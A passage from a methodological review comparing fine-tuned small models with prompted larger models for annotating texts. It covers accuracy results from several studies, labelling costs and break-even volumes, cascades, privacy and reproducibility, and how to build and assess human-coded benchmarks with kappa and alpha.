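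McLaren and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, but they note that fine-tuned encoders still beat generative models on many annotation tasks, including some of theirs. Their results imply that a study with one larger model and one prompt provides little evidence about larger models in general, because the small model could have won or lost against another reasonable choice of model or prompt.

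### Outside knowledge and inference

Törnberg's task required a good deal of knowledge that the tweets did not contain. The American test had 500 tweets, half from each party. The prompt gave GPT-4 the country, the election, the dates and the names of the two parties, and told it to use its knowledge of the country's politics. BERT was trained on 10,000 other tweets by politicians. GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 80.8% for BERT and 86.0% for the majority vote of the three experts.

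BERT assigned the wrong party to a tweet about a friend, neighbour and mother who could soon serve on the highest court in the land. GPT-4 answered "Republican" and, when asked why, said the tweet probably referred to Amy Coney Barrett, whom President Trump had nominated. The wording is not typical of either party, so an encoder can learn little that helps here, even from thousands of labelled tweets. The explanation may not describe how GPT-4 reached its answer, but GPT-4 was right on every tweet that the human coders agreed on and got right.

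Unlike most comparisons, this one tests the models against a known fact, each politician's party, so BERT could not score higher by reproducing the habits of the coders who labelled its training data. Törnberg also ran a similar test on randomly chosen users whose party was not public, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 had memorized who wrote what.

The comparison is weaker outside the United States because Törnberg used an English version of BERT throughout, even for Turkish and Polish tweets. GPT-4 was the most accurate in all 11 countries, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The task is also unusual because it involves identifying who wrote a text rather than coding what it says, so outside knowledge helps more than it does in most annotation.

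Puschmann and Meyer (2026), in *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, tested more ordinary tasks on German online news, using 36,320 human coding decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with a compact multilingual encoder fine-tuned with SetFit, a method designed for very small sets of labelled examples. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each model and the human labels.

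| Task | Labelled texts | Fine-tuned encoder | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the article political? | 944 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Is it about a given issue, such as inflation? | 2,390 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Does it support or oppose a climate measure or protest movement, or is it neutral? | 264 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The encoder was at least as good on the two simpler tasks and clearly worse on stance. Puschmann and Meyer conclude that the complexity of the task should decide which kind of model to use. They may be right, since recognising a stance often means inferring an unstated opinion. But the hardest task also had the fewest labelled texts. They trained the encoder on 80% of the texts about politics and tested it on the rest. If they split the stance texts the same way, they trained it on about 211 paragraphs and tested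 it on 53, so its 62% accuracy has a margin of error of about 13 points. That accuracy was 14 points below Claude's.

The stance labels are also the least reliable. Krippendorff's alpha among the five coders was between 0.54 and 0.62, so the majority vote used as the correct label was often close. For the other two tasks, the researchers kept only texts on which the coders agreed, which removed the hard cases for every model.

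Some tasks require knowledge that smaller general-purpose models may not have. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, prompted 48 models on nine tasks about English, old and new. One task was to decide whether an Old English noun with an ambiguous ending was singular or plural. The best models were right about 98% of the time, while Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters was right 61% of the time. The gap was far smaller on most of the other tasks. A small model fine-tuned for the Old English task would have to learn from its training examples much of what the best larger models already know.

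### Codebooks that redefine ordinary words

Fine-tuning helps most when a codebook defines a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) describes two political science projects that both label "protests". One counts rallies in support of a person or cause, and the other excludes them. A prompted model that relies on a general definition of a protest will be wrong for at least one of the projects.

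The researchers gave open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters the codebook for a dataset of political violence in Pakistan, in which a crowd attacking the police normally counts as a "violent political demonstration", not a "riot". The models did worse when the researchers replaced the label names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", although the definitions had not changed. They also did worse when the researchers shuffled the names among the definitions.

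In another test, the researchers added a note to the codebook that a category did not apply to texts mentioning an elephant, and added such a mention to some of the texts. The models rarely answered correctly for every combination of codebook and text. Deleting the definitions from one shortened codebook, leaving only the label names, improved the score.

Halterman and Keith then fine-tuned the same models with LoRA, keeping the codebook in the prompt. These are the results for Mistral-7B on three codebooks. The score is the average F1 across labels, weighted by how common each label is.

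| Codebook | Labels | Training texts | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 20,978 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Protests in the United States | 8 | 4,710 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 8,081 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

This isolates the effect of fine-tuning by comparing the same model with and without it. The study did not include GPT-4, so it does not show whether the fine-tuned model would beat GPT-4.

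Larger models probably follow definitions better, but they too can apply learned patterns instead, as GPT-3.5 did with veiled hate speech in the example described earlier. Tichý and colleagues (2026) found a milder case when they asked models to modernise the spelling of early printed English but leave proper names unchanged. The most accurate model, GLM-5.2, still changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter".

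Human coders also follow conventions that aren't in the codebook. In another of the nine tasks, models corrected the prepositions of Spanish learners of English. They accepted "buy something in McDonald's", which the human annotator had corrected. Many of the disagreements came from preferences that the annotation rules did not spell out. A model fine-tuned on that annotator's labels would learn those preferences and score higher, much as the model of Celikik and colleagues probably learned where marked spans should begin. Researchers have to decide whether such a gain is desirable, because learning a convention about spans is useful but copying one annotator's preferences about prepositions may not be.

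### Number and rarity of labels

In many projects, a few hundred labels are enough to bring an encoder close to its best performance. Bucher and Martini trained RoBERTa Large, one of their best encoders, on 50 to 1,000 texts per task. Its scores rose quickly up to somewhere between 200 and 500 texts, then levelled off.

On other tasks, accuracy keeps rising with more labels. Carammia and colleagues also had models assign subject categories, such as physics or law, to datasets in a Harvard research archive. A model could name up to three categories, and its answer counted as correct if at least one was right. LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 54.4% before fine-tuning and 84.8% after fine-tuning on 5,000 records. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 84.9% when prompted. With 76,110 training records, the small model reached 94.6%. All the scores come from the same 32,619 test records,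 so this comparison is sounder than the one with GPT-4.

A codebook with many labels also leaves fewer training examples for each one. The parliamentary training set of 1,272 questions averages 67 per policy area, and some areas had far fewer. The fine-tuned model found less than half of the questions about law and crime, regional planning, and banking. The manifesto codebook has about 57 training texts per label, which helps explain why Mistral-7B scored only 0.38 even after fine-tuning more than doubled its score.

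A prompt can define a label that the model has never seen used, but prompted models have trouble with rare labels too. Tichý and colleagues had models assign one of 139 grammatical tags to each word in eighteenth-century letters. The best accuracy was about 97%, but the best macro-F1 was only about 87%, mainly because many tags are rare. Macro-F1 was about 10% better when the prompt contained tagged letters than when it contained the full tagging guidelines. Labelled examples can therefore help a larger model without fine-tuning, provided they fit in the prompt.

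### A large lead on a small test set

Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, report one of the widest leads for a small model over recent larger ones. They had seven small models answer 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service, and expert annotators scored the 679 answers from −2 to 2 on six criteria, such as clarity and accuracy. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a generative model with 1.7 billion parameters, to reproduce the annotators' scores. Its Krippendorff's alpha with the annotators was 0.58, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5 mini, the best prompted model, 0.21 for GPT-5.2 and 0.20 for GPT-4o.

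The result's most serious weakness is that the researchers enlarged the dataset before splitting it. They reworded the prompts, shuffled the order of question, context and answer, and masked some of the words, then used 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing. Altered copies of one answer could therefore land in both sets. If the split was random and each answer had one extra copy, the copy of a test item would have a 90% chance of being in the training set. With two extra copies, the chance that at least one was there would be 99%. A model can do well on such a test by remembering the scores of answers it has already seen.

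The best model trained without the altered copies reached an alpha of 0.44, 0.19 higher than GPT-5 mini. This gives a rough but more cautious estimate of the lead, as long as the researchers kept the test answers out of that training too. The rise from 0.44 to 0.58 may come from better training, as Wang and Lee believe, or from the leak, and their experiment cannot separate the two. They could have avoided the leak by first dividing the 97 questions between the training and test sets, then altering only the training items. This would also have kept different answers to the same question from appearing in both sets.

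The test set was also small. A tenth of the 679 answers is about 68, and any altered copies add rows without adding new answers. The abstract gives the gain over the best larger model as 0.23, but the results table implies 0.33 (0.577 minus 0.246).

The larger models' scores also look oddly low. When Wang and Lee used a program to optimise the prompts and add examples, GPT-4o's alpha fell from 0.20 to 0.01 and GPT-5.2's from 0.21 to 0.05. Optimising a prompt should not normally make it this much worse, so the optimiser may have overfitted or the set-up may have been faulty. Alpha also penalises a model that ranks the answers as the annotators do but scores each one a point lower. Fine-tuning teaches a model how these annotators use the scale, which a prompted model has to infer from the rubric. A few scored examples, properly tested, might have closed some of the gap.

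### Stronger larger models

Many of the larger models in these studies are now old, and newer ones have narrowed or reversed some of the differences. On the remote-work fragments, GPT-5.5 came close to the fine-tuned encoder. On the grammatical tagging of eighteenth-century letters, newer prompted models beat fine-tuned ones. Saario-Ramsay and colleagues, who supplied the letters, had tuned models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and reached 92.3% accuracy, below the 94.3% of CLAWS, a conventional tagging program. Tichý and colleagues reached about 97% by prompting Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 scored only 2.5 points lower. The difference was widest on a letter by a lower-class woman with very irregular spelling, where the best prompted model tagged 96.3% of the words correctly and the best tuned model 84.2%.

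Preply's grammar task had the opposite result, although it also concerned English grammar and involved a recent larger model. Preply had about 187,000 training texts in ordinary modern English and used a single company's rules for spans. The tagging task had old spelling and 139 labels from a published scheme that may have been in the larger models' original training data. These differences would favour a small model on Preply's task and a larger one on the tagging task.

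Tichý and colleagues also tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but only on 115 uses of the word "like" in conversation, because of their price. Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra, and both scored lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is much cheaper. The best score was about 95%, compared with 98% for expert human annotators. With only 115 items, two or three answers can change the ranking. Gemini 4 Argon was the most accurate model on the learners' prepositions, at 93.6%. Neither task included a fine-tuned small model, so these results suggest only that the most expensive larger model is not always the best annotator. A project considering one of the newest models will probably have to run the comparison on its own texts.

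### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should have the same information. A prompted model needs the full codebook and the subject of the question, and it should also get some of the labelled examples used to train the small model. A researcher can give a small encoder background information by putting the country and date before each tweet. This would have removed one difference between BERT and GPT-4, though BERT would still have lacked GPT-4's knowledge of politics.

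A fair comparison also requires a similar amount of tuning for both models. This means trying several prompts and more than one large model on development texts, and trying several small encoders suited to the language of the texts. The choice of encoder can change which model scores higher. On the economic news, GPT-4 scored 0.84 in macro-F1, above the encoder XLNet at 0.78 but below RoBERTa Large at 0.90.

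The two models must label the same test texts. Neither Bucher and Martini nor Carammia and colleagues fully met this condition when they compared small models with GPT-4. With identical texts, a researcher can count the texts that only one model labeled correctly, which gives a more precise comparison than two separate scores. Ideally, the test labels should come from coders who did not label the training texts.

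Where the budget allows, the comparison should also include a fine-tuned larger model. Without one, a researcher who finds that a fine-tuned small model beats a prompted larger one cannot tell how much of the gap is due to training and how much to size. Evidence on how much size matters after fine-tuning is mixed. Alizadeh and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gained more than FLAN-T5 XL from fine-tuning on the same 50 examples. On the eighteenth-century letters, however, Saario-Ramsay and colleagues' fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter model was only 0.7 points more accurate than their 7-billion-parameter one.

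## What does labelling millions of texts cost?

A small model that only ties with a larger one on accuracy can still be the better choice, because it costs less per label. But a project has to build the small model first, so the saving depends on how many texts there are to label. Let F be the extra fixed cost of building the small model, N the number of texts, and c_small and c_large the cost of labelling one text with each model. The small model costs F + c_small × N in total, and the larger one costs c_large × N. The totals are equal at

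N* = F / (c_large − c_small)

and the small model is cheaper for any corpus larger than that.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that building the small model costs $5,000, and that labelling each text costs $0.00005 with the small model and $0.001 with the larger one. The break-even volume N* is then 5,000 / 0.00095, or about 5.3 million texts. Labelling one million texts would cost $5,050 with the small model and $1,000 with the larger one. Labelling 100 million would cost $10,000 with the small model and $100,000 with the larger one.

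N* depends much more on F and c_large than on c_small. If the small model in the example ran for free, N* would fall only to 5 million, whereas doubling F would double N*. F should include only the costs the small model adds: training labels, computing time and the work of training and deploying it. Human labels for the test set don't belong in F, because a project needs them for either model. A project may also have to pay F again, as Preply will when its grammar model grows from 34 concepts to more than 300.

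Training labels can be the largest part of F or a trivial one. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) sorted answers to a Walmart survey into 16 topics and estimated that human labels for training their encoder cost $11,000. Prompting GPT-3.5 without examples cost $16 for 10,000 answers, so at that price the encoder would have to label about 7 million answers to pay for itself. The encoder was more accurate, with an F1 of 96% against 79% for GPT-3.5. In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, Graehl (2026) instead used distillation to train an encoder that marks personal information in 35 languages. Labelling 49,812 additional training texts with GPT-6 Luna cost about $53, or a tenth of a cent each, and a training run cost about $5, so most of F is people's time when labels are that cheap.

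### Measured costs

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares fine-tuned encoders with larger models on four standard English datasets. The encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) ran on rented servers without a graphics processor. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran through their makers' paid services at January 2026 prices, with and without examples in the prompt. The table gives the best macro-F1 for each group and the range of costs across models and prompts.

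| Dataset | Best encoder | Encoders, per million texts | Best prompted model | Prompted models, per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 94.8 | $12–33 | 96.5 | $843–2,120 |
| Short phrases, positive or negative | 94.4 | $5–8 | 94.4 | $192–600 |
| News topics (4 labels) | 94.6 | $6–10 | 91.4 | $276–1,272 |
| Encyclopedia categories (14 labels) | 99.4 | $7–11 | 98.8 | $463–2,702 |

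The encoders were less accurate only on the film reviews, by less than two points, and cost roughly a fiftieth to a hundredth as much. However, the table leaves out F, and these encoders were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labelled texts, far more than most research projects could afford to label by hand.

Generative models show similar savings. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) trains a chess program to follow instructions such as "trade queens early", which required written descriptions of playing style for 30 million game sides (one player's moves in one game). Gemma-4-31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, described about 7.5 sides per second on a machine with four graphics processors. At that speed, the last 22.3 million sides would have taken about 830 machine-hours. A 1-billion-parameter model distilled from it finished them in about 14.

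The ratio of about 60 to 1 leaves out the teacher's work on the training data. Gemma-4-31B described 3.02 million sides for it, which would take about 112 node-hours at the same speed. Including that work, distillation cut the whole job from about 940 node-hours to about 130, roughly sevenfold. Badanin might have managed with fewer training examples, since a trial student trained for only 65 minutes made no more false claims than the teacher.

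The student was as accurate as the teacher on the main check, which looked for five kinds of claim that the game record contradicts, such as a sacrifice that never happened. The teacher made such claims in 4.7% of its descriptions, and a student trained on all of those descriptions did so in 4.5%. After Badanin removed the sets with contradictions from the training data, the student's rate fell to 0.5%. The student's short descriptions were less varied, with 58% distinct compared with 86% of the teacher's, which would matter to anyone studying their wording.

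The largest estimate comes from Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, who wanted only the elementary-school material from FineWeb-Edu, a huge collection of educational web pages. They calculated that labelling the whole collection with Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. Instead, they first discarded pages in which more than 5% of the words are usually learned after the age of 12. They trained two classifiers on a sample of pages labelled by a larger model. They ran fastText first because it is very cheap, then ran the encoder ModernBERT, which costs 50 times as much, on only the roughly 266 million pages that remained.

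The finished filter kept about 35% of the suitable texts in a test set of school reading and none of the unsuitable ones. On a second, independent set, it let through 2.48% of 6,000 passages that were too advanced, although only three of those contained concepts taught after elementary school. Li and colleagues chose to accept most of the lost recall because they preferred losing good pages to admitting bad ones. That suits a project that needs a clean collection and has more pages than it needs, but it would not suit a study of how much elementary-school material the web contains.

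*SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a missed label does more harm. Hospitals must remove names, dates, addresses and other identifiers from patients' notes before most research use, and Stanford's archive holds about 158 billion tokens of notes. The team estimated that processing the whole archive with Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost about $694,000 at the discounted batch price, or twice that at the standard price. They had Gemini label about 13,000 notes and used those to train DeBERTa v3, an encoder with 184 million parameters.

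The $694,000 estimate is probably too high. Output accounts for $670,000 of it because the team assumed the output would be 3.4 times as long as the notes. Their test notes average about 7 identifiers in 292 tokens. If listing an identifier takes 20 tokens, the output would be half as long as the notes and cost about $100,000. But the estimate leaves out the instructions sent with every note, which could add about $80,000 if they run to 1,000 tokens and the archive's notes are as short as the test notes. The total would then be nearer $200,000.

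Posada and colleagues call the encoder's running cost negligible but did not measure it. Graehl's encoder, which is about three times the size and does a similar job, labels 2,744 words per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, labelling Stanford's notes would take one processor just over a year and cost roughly $20,000 in rental, so the small model probably still saves around 90%.

In exchange, recall averaged over the nine kinds of identifier fell from 0.90 to 0.81, and precision from 0.91 to 0.85. The student missed 12% of patients' names and the teacher missed 5%, so switching to the student would leave more than twice as many names in the records. A hospital might reasonably pay $200,000 to avoid that, if its rules allowed it to send the notes to Google.

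Preply's 16-fold saving over GPT-5.4 was smaller than any in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison. Celikik and colleagues based the figure on production traffic and load tests. Their 0.8-billion-parameter model writes out its annotations, which takes longer than an encoder's single pass. Much of the saving comes from the short prompt, since a long one slows each request and takes up memory that the processor could use for other requests. The model also handles five sentences per request. It showed no measured loss of accuracy, but the 16-fold figure is for running the model and excludes GPT-5.4's work on the roughly 190,000 training records.

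### What narrows the gap

Most projects that prompt a larger model send one text at a time and repeat the whole codebook with each. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight hosted models label the content-moderation tweets that Gilardi and colleagues had used in 2023, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets per request. For six of the eight, accuracy at 100 tweets per request was within two percentage points of accuracy at one, and the cost was more than 80% lower. Asking for up to 10 variables at once lowered accuracy by about two points at most, except with GPT-5 nano.

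GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini lost 27 to 36 points at the largest request sizes and often returned answers that the program couldn't read. Mathur and colleagues had a similar problem with the older GPT-3.5, which failed to label 3.8% of survey answers at 20 per request and 41.5% at 50. Sharing the codebook across texts saves a lot when the texts are shorter than the codebook, as tweets are, but little when each text is a ten-page report.

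Discounts for work that can wait, such as the half-price batch tier in the Stanford estimate, come on top. In the illustrative example, the two together raise the break-even point almost twentyfold:

| Larger model's cost | Per text | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| One text per request, standard price | $0.001 | 5.3 million texts |
| Half-price batch processing | $0.0005 | 11 million |
| Many texts per request (80% saving) | $0.0002 | 33 million |
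| Both | $0.0001 | 100 million |

Cheaper hosted models narrow the gap further. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash, two of the models that Pipal and colleagues tested, cost $0.10. At that price, labelling a million film reviews with Valdes Gonzalez's short prompt would cost about $34, against $33 for RoBERTa. Valdes Gonzalez did not test these models, so they might label the reviews less accurately. But for short codebooks and one-word answers, a fine-tuned encoder may no longer save money. It is more likely to do so when the task needs a stronger model, a long codebook or a long answer, as Preply's did.

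### Cascades

A project can also use both models in a cascade, where the small model labels every text and the larger model relabels only those on which the small model's confidence falls below a cut-off. If the larger model relabels a share q of the texts, the average cost per text is c_small + q × c_large.

Mathur and colleagues sent a survey answer to GPT-3.5 when their fine-tuned RoBERTa gave its chosen topic a probability below 0.5. This raised F1 from 96% for RoBERTa alone to 97.5%. It cost 4.4% as much as running GPT-3.5 on every answer, not counting the $11,000 of human labels, which suggests that about one answer in 23 was sent to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 alone scored at most 83%, so it helped only because RoBERTa was often wrong about the answers it was unsure of.

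The cut-off is only useful if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels with a probability of about 0.9 are right. If the model is calibrated, about 100 of every 1,000 texts with that probability have the wrong label, and the researcher can decide whether to accept that. If the model is overconfident, 300 might be wrong, and the cascade would keep them all. Researchers can check calibration by grouping human-labelled texts by probability and calculating the accuracy in each group. If the probabilities are too high, researchers can rescale them using validation texts. The correction may stop working when the texts change, for instance if the corpus continues for years after the validation texts end.

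An encoder gives a probability for every label, but paid services often return only the label or a rough substitute for a probability. Tichý and colleagues had their prompted models output a confidence level with each annotation. In some runs this confidence tracked accuracy well enough to pick out the doubtful items, but in others the models were overconfident and it did not. Confidence therefore needs to be checked against accuracy as much in a cascade that starts with a prompted model as in one that starts with an encoder.

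### Reasons other than money

Privacy can determine the choice of model regardless of price. Many hospitals restrict sending patients' notes to an outside service, but a small model can run on the hospital's own computers. Distillation only partly solves this, because the teacher has to read the training texts. Stanford's team sent about 13,000 notes to Gemini. Graehl, who used only public text for training, warns that a project with confidential text needs an annotator that its laws and agreements permit. A cascade also sends the texts it relabels to an outside service if the larger model is hosted.

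A large organisation can run a larger open model itself. On Stanford's test notes, GPT-OSS 120B had an average recall of about 0.86, between the student's 0.81 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.90. But larger open models are slow. Graehl prompted open models that fit on one graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of memory, and they were less accurate than the encoder and labelled an estimated 2 to 15 words per second, against its 2,744.

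The second reason is reproducibility. Researchers can save a fine-tuned model's weights and produce the same labels years later, but a company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Hosted models may also vary from one run to the next. In Tichý and colleagues' test on the word "like", Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical answers in repeated runs at its two least random settings. DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.77 to 0.80, across settings up to a moderate level of randomness. Such variation need not change the overall score much. When Valdes Gonzalez ran each prompted model three times at the least random setting, the F1 scores on film reviews differed by less than a tenth of a point. Open larger models also have fixed weights, so reproducibility is an argument against hosted models more than against large ones.

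Smaller models should also use less electricity, though none of these studies measured it. Badanin's node-hours are a reasonable proxy for energy use if the machines drew similar power for both models. If so, the distilled model used about a sixtieth as much energy per game side as the teacher, and the whole job, including the teacher's share, used about a seventh of what the teacher would have used alone.

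## What makes a human-coded benchmark good enough?

A human-coded benchmark is a test set that people have labelled using a codebook. Accuracy, recall and F1 compare a model's labels with the benchmark's, so a mistake in the benchmark can lower the score of a model that was right. Researchers build benchmarks in much the same way for fine-tuned and prompted models. They define the concept, write a codebook and try it out, draw a sample of texts, and have at least two people label it independently. Then they measure how well the coders agree, settle the disagreements and lock the set until the final test.

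### The codebook

Much of the disagreement between coders starts with the codebook. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all doctoral students, labelled 100 random texts for each of 14 yes-or-no tasks from published political science. They used codebooks they had reconstructed from the original articles, and did not train together or discuss difficult cases. On one task, whether a text dealt with an adversary's domestic politics, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level. After they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, they labelled the same texts again and alpha rose to 0.64.

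Some of that rise may come from the second reading, since the coders had seen the texts before and written the new rules themselves. But several of the 13 prompted models, which had no memory of the first round, also reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders under the new rules. Two of the smallest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the clearer codebook, perhaps because it was also more complex.

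A pilot exposes gaps in the codebook early. Two or more people separately label a few dozen random texts, compare their answers and revise any rules they interpreted differently. They should write every decision into the codebook, because a prompted model or a coder hired later won't have access to what the first coders agreed in a meeting. The pilot texts should not go into the benchmark, since the revised rules fit them unusually well.

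Pushing too hard for agreement between coders can make a benchmark less valid. Coders would agree almost perfectly on whether a job advert contains the word "remote", but the answer would be a poor measure of remote work.

### Which texts to label

The benchmark should be a random sample of the corpus that the model will label, with the same mix of years, languages and sources, so that the error rate in the sample estimates the error rate in the corpus. But a random sample contains few examples of a rare category. Fang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to balance the benchmark across labels, and to sample separately from each period or source that the study will compare.

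Researchers can enrich a sample with rare cases and still describe the corpus if they record each text's chance of selection. Suppose a corpus has a million texts and a keyword search returns 50,000 of them. The researchers draw 500 texts from the keyword matches and 500 from the rest. Each sampled match had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so it stands for 100 texts in the corpus. Each of the other sampled texts stands for 1,900.

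| | Texts sampled | Positive, according to the coders | Found by the model | Each text stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matches | 500 | 200 | 180 | 100 |
| All other texts | 500 | 5 | 2 | 1,900 |

Without weights, 20.5% of the sample is positive and the model's recall is 182 out of 205, or 89%. With weights, the corpus contains about 29,500 positive texts, or 3%, and the model would find about 21,800 of them, a recall of 74%. The unweighted recall is too high because the sample has too many texts with obvious keywords, which are easy to classify. The weighted recall is right on average but imprecise, because the five positives without keywords have a third of the positives' total weight. If the model had found three of those five instead of two, its weighted recall would have been 80%.

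The remote-work model's F1 of 0.76 comes from a simpler correction that adjusts only for how common the label is. This correction can mislead when the sample includes texts chosen because they are confusing. Preply avoided weights by keeping two benchmarks, one of ordinary lessons and one with many errors. No method can make up for texts that had no chance of being selected, so a benchmark made only of keyword matches cannot measure recall.

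### Kappa and alpha

The coders should label the sample without seeing each other's answers or the model's. Their raw agreement, the share of texts on which the labels match, can be misleading. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a collection in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

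κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement to expect if each coder had assigned labels at random, in the proportions that this coder actually used. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement to expect by chance, calculated from both coders' labels pooled together. For two coders and a yes-or-no label, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, simplifies this to

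α = 1 − (n − 1) × s / (n_yes × n_no)

where n is the number of labels (two per text), s is the number of texts on which the coders differ, and n_yes and n_no are the numbers of "yes" and "no" labels.

Suppose that two coders label 1,000 texts as follows.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| **Coder A: no** | 35 | 900 | 935 |
| **Total** | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

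They agree on 930 texts, or 93%. Each coder answers "yes" 6.5% of the time, so

P_e = 0.065² + 0.935² = 0.8785

κ = (0.93 − 0.8785) / (1 − 0.8785) = 0.42

α = 1 − (1,999 × 70) / (130 × 1,870) = 0.42

The coders achieved only about 42% of the agreement beyond chance that was possible.

The two statistics differ when one coder says "yes" more often than the other. If coder A had said "yes" to all 70 disputed texts and coder B to none, alpha would still be 0.42 but kappa would rise to 0.44, so kappa slightly rewards a systematic difference between the coders. Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing labels and ordered scales, where it can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement.

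### Rare labels

If "yes" and "no" had been equally common, the same 70 disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.86. Statisticians call this gap between high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and some consider it a defect in kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label dominates. For the table above, AC1 is 0.92.

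For a study of the rare category, 0.42 is the more useful figure. When one coder says "yes", the other agrees only 46% of the time (30 of 65), and that doubt carries over to any model trained or tested on either coder's labels. AC1 is high because the coders agree that 900 texts do not belong to the category. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate any of these statistics and see where the coders disagree.

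The tasks of Nakamura and colleagues show how little raw agreement reveals on its own. These are five of the 14:

| Concept | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Gun control | 72.0% | 0.41 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.02 |

The coders agreed far more often about commercial issues than about gun control, but alpha is slightly lower for commercial issues because few texts were about them. Alpha can still be high for a rare category if coders can recognise it. The figures for negative campaigning imply that only about 5% of its labels were positive, yet its alpha is the highest of all.

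### How much agreement is enough?

The most common rule comes from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis. According to the 2004 edition, quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, researchers customarily require an alpha of at least 0.800, and 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit when tentative conclusions are acceptable. Eleven of the 14 tasks above fall below 0.667, although trained coders would probably have scored higher.

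These limits are conventions, and James cites work that finds fixed limits too rigid for complex or subjective tasks and proposes comparing a score with what a replication of the coding achieves. The score also depends on how the researcher chooses to treat the labels. In Krippendorff's example, four coders rate 12 items on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.74 if the ratings are treated as category names and 0.85 if they are treated as points on an evenly spaced scale, so the same labels fail under the first treatment and pass under the second.

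A sample's alpha or kappa is also only an estimate. In the 1,000-text example, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.31 to 0.54. With the same proportions in 100 texts, it would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Those 100 texts would include three that both coders labeled "yes", 90 that both labeled "no" and seven on which they split. Changing one label to turn a split into a shared "yes" would raise alpha from 0.43 to 0.54.

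Researchers disagree about how many texts coders need to double-code. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a text-coding program, follows Krippendorff in requiring 139 codings to establish an alpha of 0.800 at the 5% significance level for four equally common codes. The same formula requires about 1,360 for a code that applies to 2% of texts. *Testing the Reliability of Inter-Rater Reliability* (Eagan, Brohinsky and colleagues, 2020) recommends stricter practices, whichever statistic researchers use, to limit the risk of accepting a coding scheme whose true reliability is below the threshold. He, Baker and colleagues consider the calls for much larger samples overly conservative.

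The limits are most useful as a warning. Researchers who get an alpha of 0.42 should revisit the codebook, but an alpha of 0.82 does not show that the labels are right or that a small difference between two groups is real. Fang and colleagues advise deciding beforehand how closely a model must match the benchmark for the study's purpose, such as comparing groups reliably. Researchers who choose the target afterwards may be tempted to accept whatever the model achieved.

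### Settling the disagreements

After measuring agreement, researchers need one label per text. A third person may decide the disputed cases, the coders may discuss them, or three coders may take a majority vote. The choice can matter more than the agreement score. In the 1,000-text example, the coders disagree on 70 texts, so the final share of "yes" labels could be anywhere from 3% to 10%. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, object to the usual practice of improving the coding until agreement reaches an arbitrary threshold, resolving the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and then ignoring them. They show that this can produce "severely biased estimates".

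Dropping the disputed texts is worse, because it would remove 70 of the 100 texts that at least one coder labeled "yes" and leave only the clearest examples of the category for testing a model. Several of the studies described earlier tested models on such reduced sets.

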